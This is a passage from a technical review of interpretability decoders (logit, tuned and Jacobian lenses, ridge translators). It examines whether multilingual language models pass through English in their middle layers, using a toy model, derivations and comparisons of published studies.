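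Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model. Each lens associates a direction in the hidden state with each word, and they erased the direction for the unspoken word. On prompts like the one about Mars, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other lenses' directions. This is compatible with Belrose and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model, because Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output as a whole, rather than the direction for a single word. A lens can track the output through influential directions and still be poor at locating an intermediate step.

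The ranking is reversed when the lenses are judged by agreement with the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's low agreement as an advantage, since they want to see the computation and not its result. The tests for hidden words do favour the Jacobian lens, which was built to find such words and whose inventors designed the tests. But the contrast is hardly surprising, because each lens does well at what it was fitted to do.

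In about the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings, but the tuned lens still predicts the output better than the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of this advantage comes from the constant $b_j$. The matrix $A_j$ has hardly moved from the identity where it started, and when they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, a word that the tuned lens shows at these depths may reflect the average over its fitting corpus (the text used to estimate the decoder) and have little to do with the prompt. The tuned lens is therefore close, in these layers, to the lens imagined earlier, which has no bias but gives no information.

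The table lists what each decoder estimates and from what. The amount of text given for the ridge translator is the amount He and colleagues used, and the amount for the Jacobian lens is the amount Gurnee and colleagues used.

| Decoder | Fitted for each layer | Target | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | none | none |
| Tuned lens | a matrix and a constant, by gradient descent | the model's final next-token distribution | about 65.5 million tokens, from the model's own pretraining mix where available; the Pile for BLOOM and GPT-2 |
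| Ridge translator | a linear map, by penalised least squares | usually the final-layer hidden state | 100 texts from C4 |
| Jacobian lens | a matrix of average derivatives | none; the derivatives are those of the last or second-to-last layer's states | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to pretraining data |

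## Does training on the final output erase an English signal?

Wendler and colleagues decided against using a tuned lens to test whether Llama-2 passes through English on the way to a non-English answer. A tuned lens is trained to turn every middle-layer state into the model's final prediction, even when the state corresponds to English and the prediction doesn't. They argued that this training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

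Suppose that Llama-2-7B's hidden state at layer 20 is English-like on the "fleur" prompt. The model will go on to output "花", so the tuned lens minimizes its loss by already predicting "花" at layer 20, and any probability it leaves on "flower" raises that loss. The lens might therefore show "花" whether or not the state is English-like.

The objection is based on the training objective, not on measurements, and it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the state already encodes the language of the answer in a form that an affine translator can use. Otherwise the translator could not distinguish prompts that call for "花" from prompts that call for "flower". Wendler and colleagues already make this assumption in their account of the concept space, in which middle-layer states carry information about the target language along with the concept.

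The other assumption is that the fitting corpus contains enough non-English text for the translator to learn the conversion. This is less obvious for Llama-2. If someone fitted a tuned lens on 65.5 million tokens of Llama-2's own training mix, only about 85,000 would be Chinese, or roughly 340 of the 262,000 tokens in each training step.

### The case for matching the model's own output

Belrose and colleagues chose this objective so that probes are "not incentivized to learn extra information" beyond what the model has learned. If a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a probe trained on correct answers may still learn to extract "Canberra" from the hidden states. Training doesn't reward a tuned lens for this, because its target for that prompt is "Sydney".

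The worry about extra information goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). When a probe labels words' parts of speech accurately, the hidden states may contain that information, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. To find out, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word has a fixed, randomly assigned part of speech. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for the tuned lens, because its translators are affine.

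*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later tested a probe that extracts labels by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the hidden states. If a state records which word it belongs to, it contains enough information to look up that word's random label. Whether the label was in the state or supplied by the probe is then partly a matter of definition.

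A tuned lens that gives "花" at layer 20 raises the same difficulty. The state may contain both the concept and the language of the answer, with the translator combining them into a Chinese word. A control task wouldn't expose this, because the translator needs only a simple rule that uses information already in the state, and doesn't have to memorise anything.

Belrose and colleagues could be right that a translator adds no information beyond "what the model has learned" without answering the objection. That phrase covers all of the model's layers, including the late ones that turn a concept into a word of the right language. A translator that makes this conversion at layer 20 does nothing the model couldn't do, but it does it earlier than the model would, and Wendler and colleagues' question depends on when the conversion happens.

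The tuned lens's low bias doesn't answer the objection either, because Belrose and colleagues measure bias against the final layer. If a model did pass through English before every Chinese answer, a decoder that correctly detected the English would count as heavily biased. Low bias is therefore a reason to use a lens for predicting the output, but not for detecting a latent language.

### A toy model

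A small example with invented numbers makes the objection precise. It leaves out the final normalisation. Its separate axes come from a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, in which hidden states move over the surface of a globe. Tokens lie on the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other. A second horizontal axis represents the concept, and the vertical axis leaves room for other information, such as context and the language of the answer. The state starts at the north pole, moves down towards the concept, where the English words are nearest, and then travels along the equator to the Chinese word.

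In the toy model, the hidden state also has three coordinates:

- **concept** is how strongly the state represents the idea of a flower;
- **word language** is positive if the state leans towards English words and negative if it leans towards Chinese ones;
- **output language** is positive if the answer has to be in English and negative if it has to be in Chinese.

The vocabulary has two tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are

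$$u_{\text{flower}} = (2,\,1,\,0), \qquad u_{\text{花}} = (2,\,-1,\,0)$$

Both rows have a zero in the last place, so the output-language coordinate doesn't affect the logits directly. Later layers can use it, but the logit lens can't detect it. Now take a middle-layer state that leans towards English although the answer has to be in Chinese, $h = (1,\,0.5,\,-1)$. The logit lens gives

$$z_{\text{flower}} = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, \qquad z_{\text{花}} = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad p(\text{flower}) = \frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.73$$

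Suppose that the later layers produce the right word by discarding the old word-language value and putting three times the output-language value in its place. A translator can do the same in one step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Ah = (1,\,-3,\,-1)$$

The logits are now −1 for "flower" and 5 for "花", so "花" gets a probability of 0.998. This matches the model's final prediction exactly, so the loss is zero. If the answer has to be in English, the state is $(1,\,0.5,\,1)$. The same translator then gives "flower" a probability of 0.998, and the loss is again zero. This translator therefore has the lowest possible training loss on a mix of the two kinds of prompt.

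The column of $A$ for word language contains only zeros, so that coordinate doesn't affect the reading. A state that leans towards Chinese, $(1,\,-0.5,\,-1)$, also gives "花" a probability of 0.998. Wendler and colleagues' objection holds in full here, because the reading is the same whether the state leans towards English or Chinese. On a set of such prompts with Chinese answers, the logit lens has a bias of about 1.9 bits by Belrose and colleagues' measure, and the tuned lens has none. But the logit lens is biased because it picks up the English lean, which is what someone looking for a latent language wants to find.

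A different objective doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the final prediction, but it would still give "花" 0.998 in the toy model, because the map from the middle-layer state to the final state is linear and its derivative is the matrix $A$. A ridge translator that aims at the final-layer state would do the same if its penalty were small. Any decoder that replaces the later layers will reproduce the conversion they make, as long as that conversion is simple enough. In a real model the later layers aren't linear, and the average derivative may capture only part of the conversion.

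The toy translator needs examples of both output languages. If every text in the fitting corpus is English, every training state is $(1,\,0.5,\,1)$, and the translator gets no training on states whose output-language coordinate is −1. It only has to raise the word-language value from 0.5 to 3. Plain gradient descent spreads the increase over the weights for all three coordinates and the constant, in proportion to the size of each input. When this lens then decodes the state that calls for a Chinese answer, the word-language value is about 1.46 and "flower" gets a probability of 0.95, which is a stronger English reading than the logit lens gave.

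So a tuned lens can either erase or exaggerate the lean toward English, depending on the corpus, even when the model and objective are the same.

### When the state doesn't reveal the language of the answer

The objection assumes that the translator can find the output language in the state, which may be impossible in early layers. On the "fleur" prompt, the relevant position is a quotation mark, which looks the same in every language, so the model has to get the language of the answer from earlier words.

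Suppose that at some layer the output-language coordinate carries no information yet. The fitting corpus contains $n$ positions where the answer means "flower", and the hidden states at all of them are alike, although some answers are in English and others in Chinese. Write $p_i$ for the model's final distribution at position $i$ and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions. Because the states are alike, the lens has to give the same distribution $q$ at every position. Its loss is the average divergence, which splits into two parts when we multiply and divide by $\bar p$ inside the logarithm:

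$$\frac1n\sum_i D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_t p_i(t)\left[\log\frac{p_i(t)}{\bar p(t)} + \log\frac{\bar p(t)}{q(t)}\right] = \frac1n\sum_i D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p) + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The sum over $i$ on the right doesn't depend on $q$, so the lens can't change it. The last term is never negative and is zero only if $q = \bar p$. The best possible reading is therefore $\bar p$, the average final distribution over the fitting corpus.

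If the model is practically certain of each output, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 when nine in ten of those outputs are English and 0.1 when nine in ten are Chinese. The translator ignores the state's word-language value and uses its constant to set the new value to $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.10$ in the English-heavy case and −1.10 in the Chinese-heavy one. It does this whether the state itself leans towards English, Chinese or neither. An English reading of 0.9 here therefore reflects only the composition of the corpus and is not evidence of English inside the model.

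The same derivation works for states that carry some information. For each possible state $h$, the ideal reading is the average of the final distributions at all positions in the corpus that have that state:

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[p^{(m)}\,\big|\,h\big]$$

An ideal tuned lens therefore predicts the model's final output. Across the positions in the fitting corpus where the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.7, the model's final probability for "flower" averages 0.7. A real tuned lens can only approximate this because its translator is affine.

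Partial information can be added to the toy model by making the output-language coordinate noisy. Let it be 1 for English answers and −1 for Chinese ones, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\pi$ be the share of English outputs in the corpus. By Bayes' rule, the word-language value $w'$ that the translator should produce from an observed output-language value $o$ is

$$w' = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \frac{o}{\sigma^2}$$

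The left term reflects only the corpus and the right term only the state. For a prompt with a Chinese answer and a typical value of $o = -1$, the lens gives "flower" these probabilities:

| Noise in the output-language coordinate | Corpus with 90% English outputs | Corpus with 10% English outputs |
|---|---|---|
| no information at all | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| σ = 2 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
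| σ = 0.5 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

If the language of the answer becomes easier to read with depth, the rows from top to bottom correspond to successive layers. A lens fitted on English-heavy text would then show English in the earlier layers and Chinese in the later ones. This closely resembles the pattern that first suggested an English phase, but the word-language coordinate does not contribute to it.

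The fitting corpus matters most where the hidden state is least informative. He et al. found in real models that changing only this corpus can change the language of the decoded words. Tuned lenses in use are also fitted on different corpora. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026), for example, keeps the model's final predictions as its training target but fits and evaluates the lens on Indian languages, so its predictions from an uninformative state should lean much less towards English than those of a lens fitted on the Pile.

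### Evidence from real models

A result in Belrose and colleagues' paper counts against the strongest form of the objection. Earlier work with the logit lens had found that when a prompt includes worked examples with wrong answers, predictions decoded from earlier layers are often more accurate than the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and, for most models and tasks, again found a layer where the decoded answers were more accurate than the final ones. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

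A lens trained to match the final output can still show an intermediate prediction that the model later abandons. This is probably because ordinary text contains few prompts with deliberately wrong examples, so the lens's translators had little chance to learn how the later layers respond to them. By the same logic, a lens fitted mostly on English text might still show an English prediction on the way to a Chinese answer, though a lens fitted on plenty of Chinese would be much less likely to do so.

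An English signal survived in at least one published use of a tuned lens. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, applied one to Llama-3-8B with prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. For all four languages, English tokens dominated the ten highest-scoring tokens in the early and middle layers. Nie and colleagues regard the tuned lens as the more reliable variant of the logit lens and don't discuss whether training on the final output could erase an English signal.

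This shows that training on the final output doesn't always remove English words. Their presence would show that English is very strong in the hidden states only if the lens had learned to recognise the language of the answer in those layers. If the states don't yet reveal that language, or the fitting corpus gave the translator too few examples of it, the lens can't learn when to remove English, and its predictions reflect the mix of languages in its corpus instead.

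Bayazit and colleagues followed up on the objection most directly, by applying both lenses to the same hidden states. Their prompts were non-English questions from INCLUDE, a multilingual test set. They generated short continuations from the middle layers and used a classifier to identify the language. English received a substantial share of the probability with the logit lens, but the tuned lens moved probability to the language of the prompt and left little for other languages. They conclude that the tuned lens "may partly collapse" the intermediate evidence towards the final language, and note that this fits Wendler and colleagues' concern.

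Their lens could plausibly have erased an English signal, since they fitted it on equal amounts of text in 27 languages. If it had merely reproduced its corpus's mix of languages, its readings should have been spread over many of them. The readings were concentrated on one, so the lens must have used information in the states about the prompt's language. The toy translator with the zero column behaves the same way.

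But a state with little English in it would also have produced this result. Bayazit and colleagues' other measure, which compares each state with states from text in each language, also assigned less probability to English than the logit lens did. This measure isn't trained to match the model's output, so the agreement suggests that the shift away from English doesn't come only from the tuned lens's objective. The support is limited, because the model's states on a Turkish question should resemble its states on other Turkish text, whatever the model is doing with them. Bayazit and colleagues don't say which method is right.

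### What each reading licenses

The table lists the inferences that seem justified when a model is computing an answer in Chinese. They follow from the toy model and the derivation above, but no experiment has established them.

| Middle-layer reading | What one may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, from a tuned lens fitted on several languages | An affine map can recover the language of the answer from the state | Whether the state also leans towards English |
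| Chinese, from a tuned lens fitted mostly on Chinese | Very little, since the fallback is Chinese as well | Whether the state contains the language of the answer, and whether it leans towards English |
| English, from a tuned lens fitted mostly on English | The lens hasn't recovered the language of the answer | Whether the English comes from the state or from the corpus |
| English, from a tuned lens fitted mostly on other languages | The state probably resembles states that precede English outputs, because the fallback would favour another language | Whether the later layers use the English word |
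| English from the logit lens and Chinese from a tuned lens, on the same state | The state lies nearer to the English word's output vector, and the language of the answer is recoverable too | Which of the two matters for the model's computation |

The row on lenses fitted mostly on other languages offers the most promising evidence that English is really in the states, because that training corpus biases the lens against English. But a tuned lens starts out as the logit lens, so some of the logit lens's English may remain if training is short or includes a penalty for moving far from that starting point. Bayazit and colleagues, for instance, trained for at most 1,000 steps with a small penalty. A researcher could check for leftover English by training longer and seeing whether it fades.

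A suitable control could measure the fallback directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control on a different problem. It trains probes to predict which hidden states will help a model reach the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

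To test for latent language, one could take many prompts whose answers mean "flower" in different languages, shuffle the model's final outputs among their hidden states, and fit a second tuned lens on the shuffled pairs. This lens couldn't learn to read the answer's language from the states, so its probability for "flower" would reflect only the fallback. If the ordinary lens gave "flower" a clearly higher probability than the shuffled lens on prompts with Chinese answers, the difference would have to come from the states or from incomplete training. Otherwise, the ordinary lens's English reading would be no evidence that the states are English-like.

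## Learned decoders applied to non-English prompts

Only a few studies appear to have used learned decoders on non-English prompts, and their results differ. Bayazit and colleagues' tuned lens, fitted on 27 languages, mostly decoded into the language of the prompt. The three studies in the table found English words, a mixture of English and Chinese, and Hindi words. They used different models, decoders and fitting corpora, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results.

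| Study | Model and decoder | Fitting corpus | Prompts | Middle-layer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, tuned lens | not named | Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish, Chinese | mostly English tokens |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens | 1,000 texts resembling pretraining data | Chinese | "big" and "bigger", alongside the Chinese answer |
| *Indic-TunedLens* | Sarvam-1, tuned lens | web text in ten Indian languages and English | nine Indian languages and English | increasingly Hindi tokens, in one Hindi example |

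### English tokens before a wrong-language answer

Nie and colleagues studied why a model sometimes answers in the wrong language. For example, a user may ask something in Turkish and get a reply that is in English, or that begins in Turkish and then switches. They call the position of the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. When they replaced that token with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced, the share of responses entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages.

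For the lens analysis, Nie and colleagues used prompts that people had written in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, such as a request in Chinese to introduce the poet Li Bai. Llama-3-8B kept to the right language throughout in 83% of its responses to the Portuguese prompts, but only 53% for Arabic, 33% for Turkish and 32% for Chinese. They applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point in confused responses and at an output token in correct ones. At every layer they took the ten highest-scoring tokens, identified each token's language with the fastText classifier, and counted how many were in English and how many were in the target language. They also added up the probabilities for each language.

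English tokens dominated the early and middle layers for all four languages. In correct responses, target-language tokens rose steeply and overtook English in the last few layers. In confused responses, English tokens stayed dominant or increased. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model works in an English-biased concept space and that language confusion happens when the final layers fail to convert a concept into a target-language word.

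Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the positions. The confused group consists of positions where the model is about to produce a token in the wrong language, usually English. A lens reading at the last layer is the model's output, so English has to be strong there. It is more informative that the English phase also comes before correct answers, because this means that English in the middle layers doesn't indicate that the answer will be wrong.

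The lens evidently didn't recover the language of the answer from these layers. Either the model hadn't yet determined that language, or the lens was trained on too little text in languages such as Turkish to detect it.

### Which lens, and what counts as English?

Knowing what text the lens was fitted on would help to decide between these explanations, but Nie and colleagues say only that they used the public implementation of the tuned lens, without naming the weights or the text used to fit them. If that text was mostly English, the lens would also default to English wherever the state didn't reveal the language of the answer.

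This is a serious problem for the early layers, where the tuned lens that Gurnee and colleagues tested differed from the logit lens almost only in its constant, which doesn't depend on the prompt. If Llama-3-8B's lens behaves similarly, its early readings would contain much the same English tokens whether the prompt was in Arabic or Portuguese, and the agreement between the four languages would tell us little about the model. This explanation is less convincing for the middle layers, where the translator's matrix probably affects the readings more.

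Nie and colleagues don't report a logit-lens reading of the same states either, so there is no way to tell whether training the lens removed most of the English signal, a little of it or none. English clearly survived, though Wendler and colleagues had expected a tuned lens to remove it.

The language labels are another weak point. The benchmark that supplies the prompts uses fastText to identify the language of whole lines. A single token is often just a fragment, and Nie and colleagues do not report checking how well the classifier handles fragments. The script settles whether a token could be Arabic or Chinese, but often not whether it could be Portuguese or Turkish, since a string of three or four Latin letters may occur in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Even with a Chinese prompt, a meaningless Latin fragment could count as English, because fastText picks the most likely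 language for any input unless the user sets a minimum confidence.

Comparing the language counts at each layer with those for randomly drawn tokens would show how much this matters and could correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fastText labels 60% of the model's vocabulary as English and 1% as Turkish. Ten tokens drawn at random would then include six English ones on average and usually no Turkish ones, so a lens that produced only noise would appear to show strong English dominance.

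Other figures in the paper suggest that the token counts miss a lot even when the model is writing in the right language. Nie and colleagues switched off 100 neurons linked to language confusion and measured the model's last layer before and after. The share of lines in correct Portuguese rose from 74% to 97%, but the average number of Portuguese tokens in the top ten rose only from 2.86 to 3.41. For Turkish, the share of correct lines rose from 38% to 57%, while the combined probability of Turkish tokens in the top ten fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. The two measures may not come from the same prompts and positions. Still, if a model that writes almost entirely in Portuguese has only three or four recognisably Portuguese tokens among its top ten, a low count in the middle layers isn't strong evidence that Portuguese is absent. The other tokens could be punctuation, numbers or words that several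 languages share.

The same intervention, switching off 100 neurons, does support the claim that late layers matter for the choice of language. Averaged over 14 languages other than English, it raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. To find the neurons, Nie and colleagues scored each one by how much it directly raised the probability of the wrong-language token when they decoded the state with the unembedding matrix. They then chose the 100 whose scores fell most in the multilingually tuned version of the model. Like the logit lens, this score gives little credit to a neuron in the middle of the network that acts through later layers, so it was likely to favour late neurons. Switching off the chosen neurons still changed the language of the output, but the experiment doesn't test whether the English in the middle layers has any effect.

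Finally, the analysis records the language of each decoded word but ignores its meaning. If the model is about to write the Turkish word for "flower", an English "the" counts as much as "flower". Wendler and colleagues originally looked for the English translation of a particular answer. A constant fallback could hardly supply the right translation for each of more than a hundred words. Nie and colleagues' result is broader because it covers open-ended questions instead of single-word exercises, but it can't distinguish English words related to the answer from English that would appear anyway.

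### "Big" on the way to a Chinese answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of "小" (small), and the model answered "大" (big). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". The researchers take this to suggest that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English' in its intermediate layers" and separately represents the language into which it should translate its output.

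They also compared three lenses on a multilingual prompt of this kind. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both gave "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the output. The tuned lens showed the output from early on, and "big" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. With the model and prompt held fixed, the decoder trained to match the final output pushed the English word out of first place, as Wendler and colleagues had predicted.

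Gurnee and colleagues decided beforehand which word to look for in their larger test on multilingual prompts, where the Jacobian lens clearly beat the logit lens. This is a sensible way to measure whether a lens can find a known intermediate step, but it doesn't show whether a French or Japanese word for the same concept would have ranked as high.

"Big" is unlikely to be a fallback, because there is no reason for a constant that is the same for every prompt to favour the antonym of "small". However, a state could represent bigness in no particular language, and a decoder fitted mostly on English could then decode it as an English word. The logit lens partly addresses this, since it is not fitted to any corpus and still gives "big" or "large". But it uses the output vectors of English words, so the original worry about the logit lens still applies.

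### What the swap changes

Gurnee and colleagues backed up the reading with an intervention. The Jacobian lens associates each token with a direction in the hidden state, so they could exchange one word for another and let the model continue. Write $v_s$ for the direction of the word to remove, $v_t$ for that of its replacement, and $V$ for the matrix with these two columns. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the amounts of the two directions that best reproduce the hidden state $h$. The swap exchanges these amounts and leaves the rest of the state alone:

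$$\begin{pmatrix} c_s \\ c_t \end{pmatrix} = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t$$

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "big" and "long" in the model's state, and likewise "bigger" and "longer". A state with 3 units of "big" and 0.5 units of "long", for example, would then have 0.5 units of "big" and 3 of "long". The swap changed the model's answer from "大" (big) to "长" (long), so the Chinese answer evidently depends on directions that the lens labels with English words. In the same model, swapping the intermediate word gave the matching new answer in 70% of trials on 50 factual prompts with a hidden intermediate step. For example, the model had to work out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before giving its number of legs.

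This is much better evidence than a reading alone, but it doesn't show that the English form of the word matters. Rearranging the formula gives

$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Suppose that each direction is the sum of a part for the meaning, which all languages share, and a part for English, so that $v_{\text{big}} = m_{\text{big}} + e$ and $v_{\text{long}} = m_{\text{long}} + e$. Then

$$v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}} = m_{\text{long}} - m_{\text{big}}$$

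If each word's direction splits cleanly into a meaning part and an English part, the swap changes the meaning and leaves the English part unchanged. The model would then answer "长" whether it computes with the English word or with a concept that belongs to no language. Real directions won't split this cleanly, but the swap exchanges two English words, so it can hardly be a strong test of whether English is necessary.

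A better test would change the language but keep the meaning. One could replace "big" with the French "grand" in the model's state, or remove the difference between "big" and "大", and see whether the model still finds the antonym. If it did, that would suggest that English labels the concept but isn't needed to compute the antonym.

### The language name in the lens

The word "Chinese" in the readings seems to support the idea that the model thinks in English and stores the name of the language it has to translate into, but another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* complicates this. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each in an obvious but unnamed language and accompanied by a question. In the question, they replaced the direction for the language's name with the direction for another language's name, such as "French"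 in place of "Spanish" for a Spanish passage.

The effect of the swap depended on the task. When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered French instead of Spanish. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings for all of these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect.

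So a language name in the middle layers need not control the language of the output. Testing whether it does for the antonym prompt would require swapping "Chinese" for "French" and checking whether the answer becomes "grand". The "hello" result suggests that it might, but the continuation result suggests that a model can also keep to the language of its context through another mechanism that the Jacobian lens doesn't reveal. That mechanism may be what the model uses in ordinary conversation, when a user writes in Chinese and expects a Chinese reply.

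Two more readings count against a purely English interpretation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, and the Jacobian lens returned "fake", "fraud", "injection" and the Chinese character for "fake". They also applied the lens to a single learned feature of the hidden states that responds to numerical limits. The top tokens included "limit", "Limit" and "lím", the beginning of the Spanish word "límite". These directions evidently lie close to words for the same concept in several languages. That fits Wendler and colleagues' concept space, where English words are usually the nearest but not the only ones nearby.

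The lens also describes only a small part of the state. Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild hidden states from small sets of word directions, typically about 25 at a time, and these never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation. Most of the state is not a list of words, as Wendler and colleagues' token energy also indicated. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the small part matters disproportionately for reasoning, and the swaps support this claim, but "thinks in English" describes at most this part of the state.

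### A tuned lens for Indian languages

In *Indic-TunedLens*, Mihir Panchal and colleagues regard English readings on Hindi prompts as a fault in the decoder, and they fitted a tuned lens intended to avoid it. They used Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model that its developers optimised for Indian languages. They fitted the lens on eleven languages from Sangraha, a collection of text for training Indian-language models, and tested it on multiple-choice questions in ten of those languages, with 215 to 277 questions per language.

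The comparison most relevant to latent language uses a single example, a Hindi question about market concentration in monopolies. With what Panchal and colleagues call the standard tuned lens, the predictions leaned towards English tokens and their entropy varied irregularly from layer to layer. With the new lens, the entropy fell more smoothly and Hindi tokens increasingly appeared in the middle layers. They conclude that the model represents Hindi meaningfully all along and that a lens designed for English fails to show it.

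They could be right, but the fallback would explain the result just as well if the standard lens was fitted mostly on English. The paper doesn't say what text that lens was fitted on, and it doesn't count the English and Hindi tokens. The Hindi label is also uncertain because Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share the Devanagari script. Nepali makes up about 52% of the rows in the fitting corpus, compared with 10% each for Hindi and English. If the lens was fitted on text in these proportions, some of its "Hindi" tokens may reflect a fallback to Nepali.

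The larger tests compare the new lens with the logit lens, so they don't show the effect of changing the tuned lens's corpus. They also measure how often the lens's top token matches the model's final prediction, which is what the lens is trained to match. At layer 1, agreement was 13% for English, 11% for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati, while the logit lens stayed below 2% in the first 15 layers for most of the Indian languages. Panchal and colleagues take this as a sign that the states are interpretable from the start.

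But agreement was lower in layers 5 to 20, at 3% to 6% for the Indian languages. If the lens were tracking an answer as it formed, agreement should rise with depth. A lens could reach 10% at layer 1 by predicting common tokens, or by learning which token tends to follow the current one. The measurement itself also looks odd, because the paper reports that the logit lens's accuracy drops sharply at the final layer, where its output is identical to the model's and the two should always agree.

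## Refitting the same decoder on different languages

He et al. tested whether the fitting corpus can determine the language of the decoded words. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt meaning "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". They then decoded the hidden state at layer 26 with two Jacobian lenses that differed only in their fitting corpus, which was English for one and Chinese for the other. The English-fitted lens gave "London", and the Chinese-fitted lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

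Both lenses decoded the same vector from the same run of the model, so the model's computation can't explain the difference. He et al. call this dependence on the corpus used to fit the lens "corpus conditionality". It is directly relevant to claims like the one Gurnee et al. made about the English words they decoded from a Chinese prompt.

### How often the top word changes

He and colleagues averaged each Jacobian lens over 100 C4 texts in a single language. They decoded 80 prompts at the last position, where the model is about to answer, and counted how often two lenses gave different top tokens. They did this at four layers each of Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, and repeated the Qwen comparisons with lenses averaged over 300 texts. The Ministral layers are about 65% to 91% of the way through the network. In Llama-2-70B, the logit lens shows English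 through most of the same range.

| Qwen3.5-9B: different top token | Layer 21 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lenses, English and Chinese, 100 texts | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Jacobian lenses, English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Jacobian lenses, English and German, 100 texts | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Jacobian lenses, English and German, 300 texts | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
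| Ridge translators, English and Chinese, 100 texts | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Jacobian lens and ridge translator, both English, 100 texts | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Two lenses fitted on different texts might give different results even if language had no effect. To measure this, He and colleagues fitted two Jacobian lenses per language on Ministral, each on a separate set of 100 texts.

| Ministral-3-8B: different top token | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
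|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The study's most convincing result is that, at layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses never agreed on the top token, while two lenses fitted on the same language agreed on at least 90% of prompts. This is compatible with the robustness reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, because a lens can be stable when fitted on fewer texts and still give different words when fitted on texts in another language.

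For Qwen, He and colleagues fitted only one lens of each kind per language, so there are no same-language refits. But if the disagreement came from chance variation in a small sample, using three times as much text should have reduced it, and it hardly changed. The ridge translators were checked neither with same-language refits nor with more text, so some of the 91% and 94% could be noise from fitting on only 100 texts.

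The German comparison uses 90 prompts and leaves out cognates, since a word spelled alike in English and German can't show which language a lens favours. Until the last layer tested, the English and German lenses' outputs differed about as often as the English and Chinese lenses' did, so the effect isn't confined to languages with different writing systems.

This may not be purely an effect of language, though. English and Chinese web pages also differ in what they discuss, and 100 random pages in each language won't match in subject or style. Fitting both lenses on translations of the same texts would remove these differences. The choice of decoder matters too. In the last row of the Qwen table, keeping the corpus English and replacing the Jacobian lens with a ridge translator changed the top token about as often as changing the language did.

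### When the decoded language follows the corpus

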